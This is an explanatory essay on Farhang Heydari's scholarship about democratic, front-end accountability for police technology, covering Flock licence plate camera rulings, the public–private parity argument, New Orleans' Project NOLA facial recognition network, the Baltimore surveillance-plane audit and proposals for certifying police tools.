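# Farhang Heydari on police use of AI and democratic accountability

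## Who is Farhang Heydari, and why set rules for police technology before it is used?

Farhang Heydari is a law professor at Vanderbilt Law School in Nashville, Tennessee. He studies policing and the technology that police in the United States use. American police departments now have tools that recognise faces, read licence plates, locate gunshots, search hours of video and draft reports, and many of these tools use artificial intelligence. Heydari argues that the public should help set the rules for such tools before officers start using them. The idea predates his work on it, much of which he has done with others.

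Heydari studied government at Harvard and law at Columbia, where he was editor-in-chief of the law review. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Farhang Heydari Joins Vanderbilt Law Faculty*, he then clerked for two federal judges, Diana Motz of the Fourth Circuit and Kimba Wood of the Southern District of New York. He next spent several years representing victims of government misconduct at Neufeld Scheck & Brustin, a civil rights firm. In 2019 he became the first executive director of the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University School of Law that works for democratic accountability in policing and was founded in 2015 by Barry Friedman, a law professor there. Heydari led it until 2022 and then, as legal director, oversaw its lawsuits and its work on police technology. The Policing Project's *Farhang Heydari* now lists him as a senior adviser. He joined Vanderbilt as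 an assistant professor in summer 2023. He has sat on a federal subcommittee on police use of AI and written about private influence on the criminal system.

Heydari left litigation because damages awards could not repair his clients' lives and did not change police departments. In a talk to Vanderbilt students, he recalled clients who had spent decades in prison for crimes they did not commit, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Policing Accountability, Reform, and the Criminal Justice System*. In the long run, he said, "cities would rather pay the bill than do anything differently". He also said that police technology can be very effective against crime, provided that departments ask whether a given tool improves safety or merely floods the emergency line with false alarms.

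### The argument for rules in advance

Front-end accountability means setting public rules for a police practice, with public input, before the practice begins. For example, before police fly their first drone, a city council might decide how long they may keep the footage. Back-end accountability means review after the fact, through lawsuits, the exclusion of evidence, discipline or audits, as when a judge throws out evidence from an unlawful drone flight.

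Heydari's position rests chiefly on *Democratic Policing* (Friedman and Ponomarenko, 2015), which is organised around this distinction, using the terms "ex ante" and "post hoc". Maria Ponomarenko was then a fellow at New York University and later became Heydari's colleague at the Policing Project. She and Friedman credit the idea of setting rules in advance to a presidential commission of 1967 and several writers of the 1970s, above all the law professor Anthony Amsterdam. Their only complaint is that these predecessors prescribed rules for the police without working out why the police had none. Heydari has applied the idea to particular technologies and extended it to the companies behind them.

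The argument begins with how other agencies make decisions. Before a US federal agency adopts a rule that affects people's rights, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to let anyone comment on the proposal and to answer every substantive comment. If somebody sues, the court uses that record to judge whether the agency had legal authority and reasoned sensibly. Under the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, the agency may not defend itself with reasons it thought of later. States have similar statutes. Towns and cities have looser requirements, but state law still imposes procedures meant to keep their decisions open and reasoned.

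Police departments are mostly exempt from all this. They act under broad grants of power to enforce the criminal law, which legislatures wrote long before today's methods existed, and they seldom publish or debate their internal manuals. Friedman and Ponomarenko attribute the exception partly to legal doctrine. An agency must consult the public when it alters rights or obligations, but the police in theory only enforce existing law, so the duty doesn't cover their methods. Reformers also gave the police a great deal of autonomy because political machines had run city forces corruptly and badly. Elected officials have little wish to reduce that autonomy, since voters may blame them if crime then rises.

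Voters have some control over the police, since mayors can dismiss chiefs and most sheriffs are elected. Friedman and Ponomarenko think this control is too coarse, because an executive will usually leave the police alone while crime stays low, and an election for sheriff doesn't settle specific questions about drones.

That leaves the courts, which mostly decide only whether the police violated the Constitution. A constitutional practice can still be useless, cost more than it is worth, or do harm that nobody has measured. Judges also tend to review police practices one case at a time, when a defendant asks them to exclude evidence or, less often, when somebody sues for damages. This works better for a dispute about one officer and one suspect than for surveillance of everybody who drives down a road.

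The article therefore concludes that police should act only with democratic authorisation, which may come from a specific statute, rulemaking with public comment, or some other process that involves the public. This requirement applies where an old general grant of power does not plausibly cover the new practice. The authors allow secrecy where operations need it, and they concede that most American police forces have 25 officers or fewer and cannot run a rulemaking on the federal model. They would also keep review after the fact, but they consider it insufficient on its own.

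If legislators have good political reasons to leave the police alone, it is not obvious why law professors' arguments would persuade them to start writing rules. Friedman and Ponomarenko recognise this problem and turn back to the courts, which they think are poorly suited to writing police policy but could make others write it. They argue that judges should give no deference to practices that lack public authorisation and should offer a safe harbour to those that have it.

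"For the most part, those tools are completely unregulated," Heydari said of police technology in NYU Law's *Can law enforcement be both tech-driven and just?*, an interview posted on 22 November 2019. He added that there were decades-old statutes on wiretapping but none on face recognition, iris scanning or predictive policing. His description is now partly out of date. More than a dozen states have passed laws on facial recognition, drones or licence plate readers, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Stateline's 2026 news report *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, and California and Utah now require police to disclose when AI has helped to write a report. But Stateline also found no consistent national framework and described the state laws as limited and uneven, so Heydari's remark still holds for many tools in many states.

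### The courts and the Flock cameras

Licence plate readers are a fair test of the claim about courts, because judges ruled on them repeatedly in 2026. The leading supplier is Flock Safety, whose solar-powered cameras stand on poles and traffic lights and photograph every passing car. The system stores the plate, the time, the place and features such as make and model. Police can search these records later, often including those from other towns and states.

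The legal question is whether such a query counts as a "search" under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that obtaining a person's phone location records from cell sites was a search, and in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it reached the same conclusion about location data stored by Google. Neither case involved cameras on a public road.

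In early October 2026 Judge Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, decided *United States v. Kyle*. Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, had noticed a car with California plates on the highway and looked it up in Flock's database. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reason. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he had seen no violation and had nothing to investigate. The query returned a month of the car's movements, with more than fifty sightings across several states. Hill held that this was a search, called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance", and excluded the evidence police had found in the car. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reproduces a passage in which she wrote that people expect a friend to mention having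 seen them near the shops, but do not expect a stranger to have a 30-day log and photographs.

Other judges disagreed. A federal court in Virginia had upheld the city of Norfolk's camera network in January 2026, and in September a federal judge in California, Virginia Phillips, held that querying Flock's database is not a search. In November Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama refused to follow Hill. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis reasoned that the cameras yield only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road, and that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities".

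Commentators disagree about which way the law is moving. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2026) reads the recent cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional, whereas Reason said that almost all the challenges so far had failed. Reason's description fits the reported results better. A federal appeals court may soon rule on the issue. Defence lawyers have asked it to void an armed robbery conviction that followed a warrantless Flock search, according to *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search* (Runnels, 2026).

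The rulings support much of what Friedman, Ponomarenko and Heydari say about courts. They came late. Police in Texas ran a single search across 83,000 cameras in May 2025, and about seventeen months passed before a federal judge held that any such query needed a warrant. (A Virginia state court had ruled against the cameras earlier, in *Bell*, but according to Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*, that state's Court of Appeals has since rejected the decision.) The rulings also came case by case, so a driver's protection now depends on which court hears the case. Because they were decided on the meaning of one word, no judge had to decide whether the cameras solve enough crime to justify their cost, or who besides the local police should be able to search them.

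Orin Kerr, a Stanford professor who specialises in the Fourth Amendment, has given another reason to expect little from judges here. In a lecture that Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* published in November 2026, he argued that courts have two coherent options, treating the cameras as always a search or as never one on public roads, and that most people will probably want something in between. Judges have no good way to draw that middle line. If the rule depended on the number of cameras in a town, police would install just fewer than the limit. If it depended on combining data from different cameras, it would be hard to say how much was too much. Kerr was making a point about constitutional doctrine, but it considerably strengthens the case for front-end rules. A legislature may pick a number without deriving it from the Constitution. It can order police to delete records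 after a fixed period or require a case number for each query, and it can revise those rules two years later. It may also plan for what the cameras will be able to do next, which Lewis said a court may not do.

The rulings are mixed, though. Hill imposed a warrant requirement, a stricter rule than many city councils would adopt, without waiting for a vote. Her decision settles only that case, and Flock expects it to be overturned on appeal. Still, a court may be the only institution to act where elected bodies have set no rules.

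Flock Safety responds that communities typically adopt its cameras through democratic processes, including city council votes. Such votes provide some front-end accountability, and more than many police tools have had. But a vote to buy cameras does not necessarily settle who may search them or for what reason, which were the issues in *Kyle*. Much of the public argument has come after installation. *As Flock surveillance spreads, Virginia communities push back* (Falayi, 2026) reported that residents of several Virginia communities were protesting in August 2026 against cameras already on their streets. By November, on Tokson's count, more than 80 cities had cancelled their plate reader contracts or declined to renew them. Friedman and Ponomarenko had predicted in 2015 that police policy changes once the public is informed and has a voice. The cancellations support that prediction and also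 suggest that many councils had bought the cameras before hearing what residents thought.

### Two objections

Police may ignore the rules. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that police in Oakland, California, had ignored the city's surveillance ordinance. That is only an allegation, and Oklahoma is a better example. The state has privacy statutes and a 2016 law on plate readers that legislators meant for catching uninsured drivers. Police across the state nonetheless used Flock's cameras to gather evidence for prosecutions, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024). According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Studies License Plate Readers Impact on Privacy* (2025), a defence lawyer, Shena Burgess, told a legislative hearing in October 2025 that the practice broke state law. She said she had first noticed it through a remark by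 a deputy from the Tulsa County sheriff's office, which also employed the deputy in *Kyle*.

The best reply also comes from Oklahoma. In September 2024 a McClain County court excluded plate reader evidence in *State v. Ifabiyi* because state law prohibited the technology, according to *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024), an Oklahoma House of Representatives press release from Tom Gann, a Republican legislator and critic of the cameras. Because the court had a statute to apply, it could decide the matter without a theory of privacy on public roads. A rule made in advance strengthens later review by the courts because it gives judges something definite to enforce. But the rule still depends on that review. One county court's decision did not stop the practice elsewhere, and officers can easily satisfy a requirement to type in a reason, as Alaniz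 showed. Some misuse is plainly personal. A former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to using police databases and Flock cameras to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals, Stateline reported. Flock says that misuse is rare and that its permanent logs help to expose it.

Heydari gave a different reply, drawn from practice, when he told the Vanderbilt students that officers carry out rules they helped to shape, so reformers should involve them early. His example was Nashville, where the police had dismissed a community study that found racial disparities in traffic stops. The mayor asked the Policing Project to redo the analysis and hold focus groups with residents and officers. The Project confirmed the disparities, and the department stopped using traffic stops to fight crime. By Heydari's account, stops then fell by roughly 95 per cent with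 no corresponding rise in crime. This is decent evidence for persuasion but weaker evidence for ordinances, since the police gave up the tactic because somebody convinced them it did not work.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a local majority may knowingly approve surveillance that falls mainly on a minority. The front-end process would then have worked as designed and still produced an unjust result. Heydari's own remarks show how this could happen, since the people who vote on police technology include those who have no contact with police. After the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, he told Ben Miller in *Farhang Heydari*, a profile for the magazine *Government Technology*, that "the part of society that never interacts with police" was only starting to understand the problems.

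Friedman and Ponomarenko have a partial answer. They pair democratic accountability with the rule of law, which for them includes treating people alike unless there are rational grounds for a difference, and they would leave constitutional rights to the courts however a council votes. Requiring officials to answer objections in writing also puts the minority's case on the record, where a judge or a journalist can find it. The Nashville example points to a more practical step, measuring who bears the burden and publishing the result. But none of this guarantees that the minority wins the vote, and a court that looks only for a constitutional violation may find none.

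How much the objection matters probably depends on the tool. Flock's cameras photograph every car that passes, so the majority bears part of the intrusion, which may be one reason so many cities have backed out. Residents of a single district with gunshot sensors or extra patrols would not have that protection.

Shared databases also mean that the people being watched may have no vote in the place that runs the search. The Texas search of May 2025 was for a woman who authorities said had self-administered an abortion, and it included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. According to Sanders, the sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that the search was for her safety. Whatever the motive, Illinois voters had no say in the sheriff's decision to search. A council can limit which outside agencies may search its own cameras, but it cannot control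 what cameras elsewhere record when its residents travel. Those rules would have to come from a state or Congress.

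## Does it matter whether police technology is public or private?

Rules for police technology usually bind government bodies, yet much of what police learn about people's movements comes from equipment the government doesn't own. A council may carefully regulate its own cameras while the same officers get footage from a shopkeeper's camera that no rules cover. In *The Private Role in Public Safety*, Heydari (2022) argued that the label "public" or "private" is a poor guide to harm, and that lawmakers should base rules on the harm instead. The article covers the whole criminal system, from emergency calls to parole, so technology vendors are only one of its subjects.

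Heydari begins by noting the irony that many reformers condemn private prisons and private surveillance companies but want cities to hire private community groups to do work that police now do. Both positions can be right only if something other than private status makes some arrangements harmful.

### Three kinds of private influence

"Privatisation" usually means that a government pays a company for goods or services. Heydari uses a broader term, "private influence", for all the ways non-state actors shape the criminal system, and divides it into three kinds.

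Outsourced goods and services are those a government deliberately contracts for, such as facial recognition software. The more complicated the product, the more discretion passes to the seller. A police department that buys the software seldom knows how well it works on the street or whether it makes more errors for one race or sex, so it depends almost entirely on the vendor.

Government appropriation means police extend their reach with private money, equipment or data, often with the owner's consent. Private foundations have helped police acquire surveillance planes in Baltimore, phone-cracking technology in San Diego and networked cameras in Atlanta. Businesses also give police live access to their own cameras.

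In private volunteerism, private people take the initiative and police respond. The ordinary example is a phone call to police. Of the about 61.5 million people who had contact with US police in 2018, more than 35 million initiated it. A newer example is Neighbors, an app from the doorbell camera company Ring that makes it easier for residents to share video with police. A resident who sends in footage of a stranger helps decide what officers look into. A department can refuse a contract or a donation, but it has much less control over what people report.

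### Four complaints about privatisation

Critics complain that private actors escape democratic control, work in secret, avoid legal limits and chase profit. Heydari accepts all four complaints but replies that public bodies have the same faults.

Critics complain that companies answer to shareholders, not voters. But most prosecutors and sheriffs run unopposed, many people with criminal convictions cannot vote, and most states count prisoners as residents of the district that holds the prison, which shifts political weight from cities to rural areas. More recently, Aronczyk (2026) reported in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* that New York's police paid for and adopted surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require. This evidence shows that elections are a weak check, but they are still better than none, since a sheriff who runs unopposed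 this year may face a challenger at the next election. Heydari's better point is that private arrangements vary widely. Officials at least negotiate the terms of a contract, whereas a foundation's gift can bypass the budget altogether.

Secrecy is common among both companies and police. Open records laws mostly do not reach companies, and some vendors claim trade secrets or make police sign non-disclosure agreements. Police withhold disciplinary records and body camera footage, and some practise "parallel construction", hiding the true source of their evidence by manufacturing another. New Orleans police had used facial recognition despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). Heydari adds that some companies build public dashboards and search logs into their products. But a department that hides a record may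 be breaking a legal duty, and a journalist can sue for it, while a company often has no such duty.

Heydari's evidence is strongest on legal accountability. The Constitution mostly restrains the state, so private guards typically need no legal cause to stop or search somebody, and police may use what the guards find. But courts have made the limits on police hard to enforce. A claim of racial discrimination under the Equal Protection Clause requires proof of intent, and the doctrine of qualified immunity shields many officers from damages. In one case a court granted immunity to officers who had fired a Taser at a man soaked in petrol, knowing that it would set him alight. Heydari identifies an advantage on the private side, where guards lack the same immunity and employers can usually dismiss them at will, without the union contracts and civil service boards that protect police.

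Complaints about profit usually concern private prisons, whose owners earn more when more people are imprisoned. Public bodies have similar incentives. In some places fines and fees supply most of the local budget, and forfeiture laws let police keep property they seize from suspects, even without charging anyone. Such money can pay for surveillance that no council has approved. Heydari cites reports of a phone-tracking device in Boston and a secret drone programme in Chicago.

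These examples come from many places and show every fault in both public and private technology, so a lawmaker should not rely on that label alone. But Heydari does not measure how often each fault occurs, so the label may still be informative. Heydari also largely sets aside the moral view that only the state may punish people or use force on them. Anyone who holds that view will think the label matters even where the harms are equal.

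Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, puts more emphasis on the companies. In *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (2017), Joh argued that the firms selling surveillance tools have too much power over the departments that buy them. For example, Harris Corporation, the leading maker of cell-site simulators, used non-disclosure agreements that kept police from discussing the devices, which imitate phone masts to locate phones.

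Heydari cites this work repeatedly and does not dispute it, but treats vendors as one case of a wider pattern. Joh's emphasis seems right for outsourced tools, because misconduct by public officials elsewhere does not make a department any less dependent on the vendor it has contracted with. Extending open records laws to contractors would help with secrecy, but police would still depend on software that they cannot inspect or easily replace. Heydari and Joh agree more than this contrast suggests. Joh had earlier criticised legal scholars for treating private policing as "a monolithic entity", and Heydari warns against much the same mistake.

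### Parity and the market in private data

Heydari's remedy is parity, a presumption that public and private actors who do the same public-safety work should face comparable governance. The presumption allows for differences. Legislators might hold private guards to the Fourth Amendment's limits on arrest, or make them disclose evidence that helps a defendant. But they need not give guards the job protections of civil servants or make every shop that hires one go through a public budget process.

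Heydari suggests that whoever sets the police budget should also approve any donation of significant value. Mary Fan, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2023, illustrated the need for this with Baltimore's surveillance planes, which could film 90 per cent of the city. A Texas billionaire promised to fund the $3.7 million pilot, and the money passed through a foundation whose director did not know what it was for.

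Heydari also applies parity to the data market. Brokers sell licence plate records, facial images, iris scans and detailed personal dossiers, and police can buy information that they might need a warrant to collect themselves. Heydari would not ban these purchases, because investigators have always relied on private sources and a private company that holds data can resist police demands for it. Officers can search a government's own plate or DNA database without asking a judge, whereas Apple fought an order to help unlock an iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting, and Microsoft has challenged secrecy orders attached to search warrants. Heydari would keep that separation but close the legal gap that lets police avoid the warrant requirement by buying data. Utah has done so for plate readers. Its agencies may not use privately captured plate data without a warrant or court order unless the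 private body meets certain conditions. A 2021 Senate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, aimed to close the gap for purchases from brokers.

The argument about custodians probably depends on who the customer is. Apple sells phones to the people whose data police want, so it has a commercial reason to resist handing that data over. A company that sells searches to police departments has much less reason to protect the drivers in its database.

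Fan's review praised Heydari's "wise, balanced voice", although Jotwell exists to recommend work that its reviewers like. Fan did object to Heydari's claim that *Carpenter*, the phone location case, was a step towards parity because the Supreme Court required a warrant for data that a private company had collected. Fan replied that the warrant rule applied only because police wanted the data, and that the Fourth Amendment still leaves the company free to track people for its own purposes. Fan is right, and this limits how far *Carpenter* supports Heydari's argument. The decision brings the rules for police tracking a phone directly closer to the rules for police getting its records from the carrier, but it does not put the carrier and the police under the same rule. Fan also asked how Heydari would rework constitutional doctrine, beyond new legislation. The article suggests revising the private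 search doctrine, which lets police repeat a private person's search without a warrant, but it does not say what should replace it.

### The same recordings by four routes

Suppose cameras outside a row of shops have recorded one driver's trips for a month, in a city with no surveillance ordinance. Police could obtain the recordings in any of these ways. Heydari does not make this comparison, so the last column applies the article's proposals to each one.

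| Route | Outside approval now | Warrant now | Under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase: police buy the records from a broker | Ordinary budget and purchasing rules | Usually none | A warrant for a long record of movements; a contract that the public can read |
| Donation: a police foundation pays for the records | Often none | Usually none | The same warrant rule; approval of the gift by whoever sets the police budget |
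| Subscription: police pay a yearly fee to search a company's database | Ordinary budget and purchasing rules | Courts disagree | The same warrant rule; published figures on searches |
| Volunteer's offer: the owner sends the recordings unasked | None | Usually none | The same warrant rule before police use a month of tracking; a record of the offer |

The driver loses the same privacy each time, but the rules depend on who paid and who acted first. Parity would remove most of that variation. Some should remain, because a shopkeeper should be able to give police a clip of a robbery without anyone's permission, and police should be able to watch it without a warrant. The rule therefore needs a threshold, perhaps a number of days of tracking. Heydari does not propose one. A legislature would have to set it, because it is the kind of line Kerr thought judges could not draw well.

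Police have also used workarounds that the table does not list. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* reported in 2025 that Milwaukee's police were considering giving a company 2.5 million jail booking photos in exchange for facial recognition licences worth $24,000. Police in San Francisco and Austin had avoided local limits by asking other police agencies to run searches for them. That method involves no private body, so a rule aimed only at the gap between public and private would not cover it. A safer rule would apply whenever police use the result, wherever it came from.

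### Project NOLA

Project NOLA, a non-profit in New Orleans, is a large-scale test of these ideas. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded it in 2009. According to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), it gathers video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property. The hosts pay fees to connect their cameras. In 2022 Lagarde added live facial recognition, which ran on about 200 of the cameras by late 2025. The software compares passing faces with "hot lists" of some 250 people and alerts the staff to a match. Some of these people are wanted by government agencies, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative because they appear to be involved in serious crime.

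The city did have front-end rules. Its council banned facial recognition in 2020, then voted 4–2 in July 2022 to let police request it when investigating violent crimes, Police Magazine (2022) reported. The new ordinance also required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee the technology's use. But the council had assumed that police would do the searching, the Marshall Project pointed out. Lagarde told Axios for *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network* (2025) that individual officers downloaded Project NOLA's app and signed up for alerts, and that Project NOLA had no formal contract with the city, which left the council without one to vote on.

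Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might violate the ordinance, and the *Washington Post* exposed the arrangement a month later. Council members considered a new ordinance to authorise live alerts. Its sponsor withdrew it that August after several postponements, and a spokesperson said it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

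The relationship continued after the pause. In December 2025 Lagarde told NPR that Project NOLA was still running searches for state and federal agencies and sending the city's police "unsolicited" tips. The word "unsolicited" matters because the ordinance forbids police to solicit alerts from outside providers, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*, an article favourable to the network. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, reported in 2026 that a resident had complained about officers sending photographs to Project NOLA. The department dismissed the complaint, saying such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. In August 2026 Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a hostile account, reported that the network was still adding cameras.

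The city has meanwhile kept control over technology that goes through city government. In August 2026 the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The following month the city refused money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (2026). Public records laws do not cover Project NOLA, however, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. Residents may therefore learn more about the police drones than about Project NOLA's cameras.

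All this strongly supports the case for parity. But the distinction between public and private still matters a good deal while the law depends on it, because private ownership took the searches outside the ordinance. Kirkpatrick, who favours the technology and would like the city to run its own system, told NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Lagarde thinks his network is more accountable than a government one because hosts can unplug their cameras whenever they like, but the hosts are not the people whose faces the cameras scan.

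Private custody has also not worked here as the check Heydari hoped for. Lagarde asks for a case number with each police request, which is a safeguard, but he also sends police information they have not asked for. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana warned that if the city built its own system, federal or state officials might take it over. That risk is serious, but private ownership has not kept federal agencies away from Project NOLA's searches.

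The network also has real benefits. When ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, the network's cameras found two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes after state police had sent their details, according to Project NOLA. A parity rule could preserve such uses. The council could apply its limits whenever city police act on a facial match, whoever ran the search and whether or not an officer requested it. It could also require the same examiners and reports. Such a rule would not bind state or federal agencies or stop Project NOLA from scanning faces. As Fan's objection implies, limiting that scanning would require a separate law on private facial recognition. Parity is compatible with such a law, but Heydari's proposals on surveillance mostly concern police access.

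### Burdens on small groups, and weaker rules for police

Rules designed for a police department could force a neighbourhood mediation group to close, since it may have only a handful of staff and no lawyer. Heydari says parity does not require identical treatment, but would not exempt community groups, because they can misuse power too and no single group speaks for everyone in a neighbourhood. Heydari would require them to provide basic data, disclose their funding and have some means of disciplining misconduct. One reason is that cities otherwise cannot tell whether the work succeeds. Philadelphia, for example, had never completed an evaluation of its main violence-interruption programme, according to a 2021 newspaper editorial that Heydari cites.

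The article leaves open how much paperwork is too much. Exempting small organisations would be a poor solution, since a small non-profit can run thousands of cameras. It would make more sense to scale the duties to what a group can do to people, so that one with live facial recognition has far more duties than one with a telephone line.

Parity could also come from relaxing the rules on police. If a shopkeeper may film the street all day, a police department might claim the same freedom. In a footnote, Heydari supports parity with a theory from the law professors William Baude and James Stern, under which courts would ask whether an officer did something that would be unlawful for a private person. That test could leave police free to run cameras and compile the results wherever the law lets anyone do so.

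Heydari does not answer this objection directly, but the article's main proposals take the opposite approach, adding duties for private actors or for the police who rely on them. There is good reason to keep to that approach, because police can use what they record to arrest and jail people. A shopkeeper mostly lacks those powers, so giving police the same freedom to watch would carry more risk.

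## How should police technology be tested and certified?

A council can't write good rules for a police tool unless it knows what the tool does, whether it works and whom it may harm. The Policing Project judges a technology by whether it is legal, ethical and democratically accountable. A tool is legal if it respects constitutional and other rights. It is ethical if designers and police can keep social harms such as lost privacy and needless arrests low. It is democratically accountable if police have been open about it and consulted communities before adopting it.

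Under a longer checklist, evaluators first ask what problem the tool should solve and what evidence there is that it does so. They consider its harms only if there is a concrete benefit, and then ask whether rules could reduce those harms to an acceptable level. If no rules could, a ban may be right.

### The planes over Baltimore

In 2020 Friedman, Heydari, Emmanuel Mauleón and Max Isaacs applied this approach to the planes that photographed Baltimore for its police. *Policing Police Tech* (Friedman, Heydari and colleagues, 2022) traces the planes back to CitiWatch, a network of street cameras that the city announced in 2005. Officials held public hearings on CitiWatch and won over many residents who had worried about their privacy. In 2016 police added planes without telling the public, and used them to investigate incidents ranging from shootings to unlicensed dirt bikes. When journalists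 exposed the flights that August, the department replied that the planes merely extended CitiWatch, but public anger soon ended the flights.

The planes returned in May 2020, this time openly, for a six-month pilot funded mostly by Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropy. Arnold Ventures also funded the Policing Project's audit, according to Wasileski, Ficenec and Nader (2020), who surveyed residents about the planes. Sharing a funder with the programme is awkward for an independent auditor, although the audit's findings were not favourable to the programme.

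The Policing Project (2020) found that each plane photographed about 32 square miles once a second. A person appeared as one or a few pixels, too few to identify anyone. Analysts at Persistent Surveillance Systems, the company that flew the planes, followed the dot until it passed a street camera or licence plate reader that could capture a face or a number plate. One person they tracked passed more than 70 cameras. The planes did not fly at night, but a plate reader could find the same car again the next morning.

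The auditors read documents, interviewed police, company staff and community leaders, and joined regular calls about the pilot, though the pandemic kept them from visiting. They found that police had mostly kept to their contract with the company, with two large exceptions. The contract described tracking people to and from the scenes of serious crimes, such as shootings and armed robberies. Police lawyers then approved "Supplemental Requests", which did not have to start at a crime scene. Analysts used these requests to watch the home of a suspect's mother over two days and track her visitors, and to follow a car over three days and list eleven places where it stopped.

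The other exception concerned the contract's 45-day deadline for deleting images that no investigation needed. Whenever detectives asked about a crime and the planes had relevant images, the company kept the whole day's photographs of the city. Detectives asked often enough that the company kept most of the pilot program's images indefinitely.

These facts mattered to the legal test. In early November 2020, a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, voted two to one to let the programme continue. The majority mistakenly believed that police could follow a person for twelve hours at most and that the company discarded unused images after 45 days. The auditors had warned the city's lawyers about such errors before the hearing, but the lawyers' correction did not fix the main ones. Friedman, Heydari and Isaacs therefore filed a brief on the day they published the audit.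 It urged the court to withdraw the decision because it rested on wrong facts, and took no position on whether the planes were constitutional.

By then the pilot had ended, and the city did not resume the flights. The full court later held that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment, according to the Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore’s Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Program*. In its *Featured Resources*, the organisation says that the court cited the audit and that the audit was a factor in the city's decision to end the programme.

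The auditors could not determine whether the planes passed the ethical test, because the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had not yet published its study of whether they helped to solve crimes. The Policing Project's own checklist tells evaluators to consider harms only after they have found a concrete benefit. The auditors accepted a plausible benefit instead, so they could describe the harms but not judge whether the benefits justified them. They concluded that the choice of flight paths and camera sites made racial disparities inevitable. Police and the company had sometimes spoken of covering 90 per cent of Baltimore, but 99 per cent of flights in the first five months followed two routes over the east and west of the city.

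The programme was more democratically accountable than in 2016 but still fell short. A city board approved the contract, but it could only accept or reject what police and the company had drafted. The city council had no power to write rules because Maryland's legislature controlled Baltimore's police. The auditors wanted the state to give the city that power. They also recommended requiring a judge's approval for some kinds of tracking, giving defence lawyers access to the images, and penalising those who broke the rules. They left it to Baltimore to decide whether to fly at all.

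The Policing Project has also audited individual products. For example, it audited the privacy of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. But such audits take a team of lawyers months, and few of the more than 18,000 police agencies in the United States will ever have one done.

### Why binding rules are scarce

*Policing Police Tech* addresses that problem of scale. Friedman, Heydari, Isaacs and Katie Kinsey, all then at the Policing Project, spoke with more than 50 people from government, industry and civil society. They wanted to know whether soft law (standards that work through markets or reputation) could help where hard law (binding statutes and regulations) is missing.

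They identify five obstacles to hard law. Technology changes faster than legislation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, reported "massive gains in accuracy" in face recognition over about five years, so a statute based on the old error rates would soon have been out of date. Legislators also lack information, sometimes because police lack it themselves. In 2021, government auditors found that 13 of the 14 federal law enforcement agencies that reported using outside face recognition systems did not know which systems their staff used. Few legislators have the expertise to judge a machine learning system, even when they know that police have it.

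The fourth obstacle is political. Elected officials respond to organised groups and to their chances of re-election, which economists call a public choice problem. Police unions and vendors lobby against limits, which adds to legislators' fear of being blamed for crime. Finally, government is fragmented. Police departments mostly buy the same off-the-shelf products, so it makes little sense for each town to test the same algorithm, yet the Constitution limits how far Congress can regulate local police.

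Friedman and colleagues argue that vendors are in a race to the bottom. Police buy whatever promises the most security, and vendors compete to gather more information about the public. A company that invests in privacy gains little, because voters cannot see the difference and do not buy the technology.

This describes the incentives well, but vendors do not always follow them. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, agreed in 2019 not to put face recognition on its cameras after its ethics board warned of the risks. In 2022, nine board members resigned because Axon had announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, and Axon then paused the project. The board could not force Axon to follow its advice, but pressure on a company's reputation can evidently change what it does.

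### What a certificate would cover

Certification is a more formal way to apply that pressure. A vendor would submit a product to an independent body, which would review how well it works and how it affects privacy, racial justice and civil liberties. Buyers already use similar schemes for organic food and energy-efficient appliances. Police chiefs could use the reviews to compare products without relying on sales pitches, and councils could read them before voting.

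The certifier would first have to choose between setting a pass mark and describing each product. Suppose one plate reader deletes its records after 28 days and another after 120. A certifier with a 30-day limit would pass only the 28-day device. A descriptive scheme would certify both and state on the label how long each keeps its records, much as a diamond report gives a stone's cut and clarity. A mixed scheme would give each device a grade. For a street-camera network like CitiWatch, the label might state how long footage is kept and which other systems can use it.

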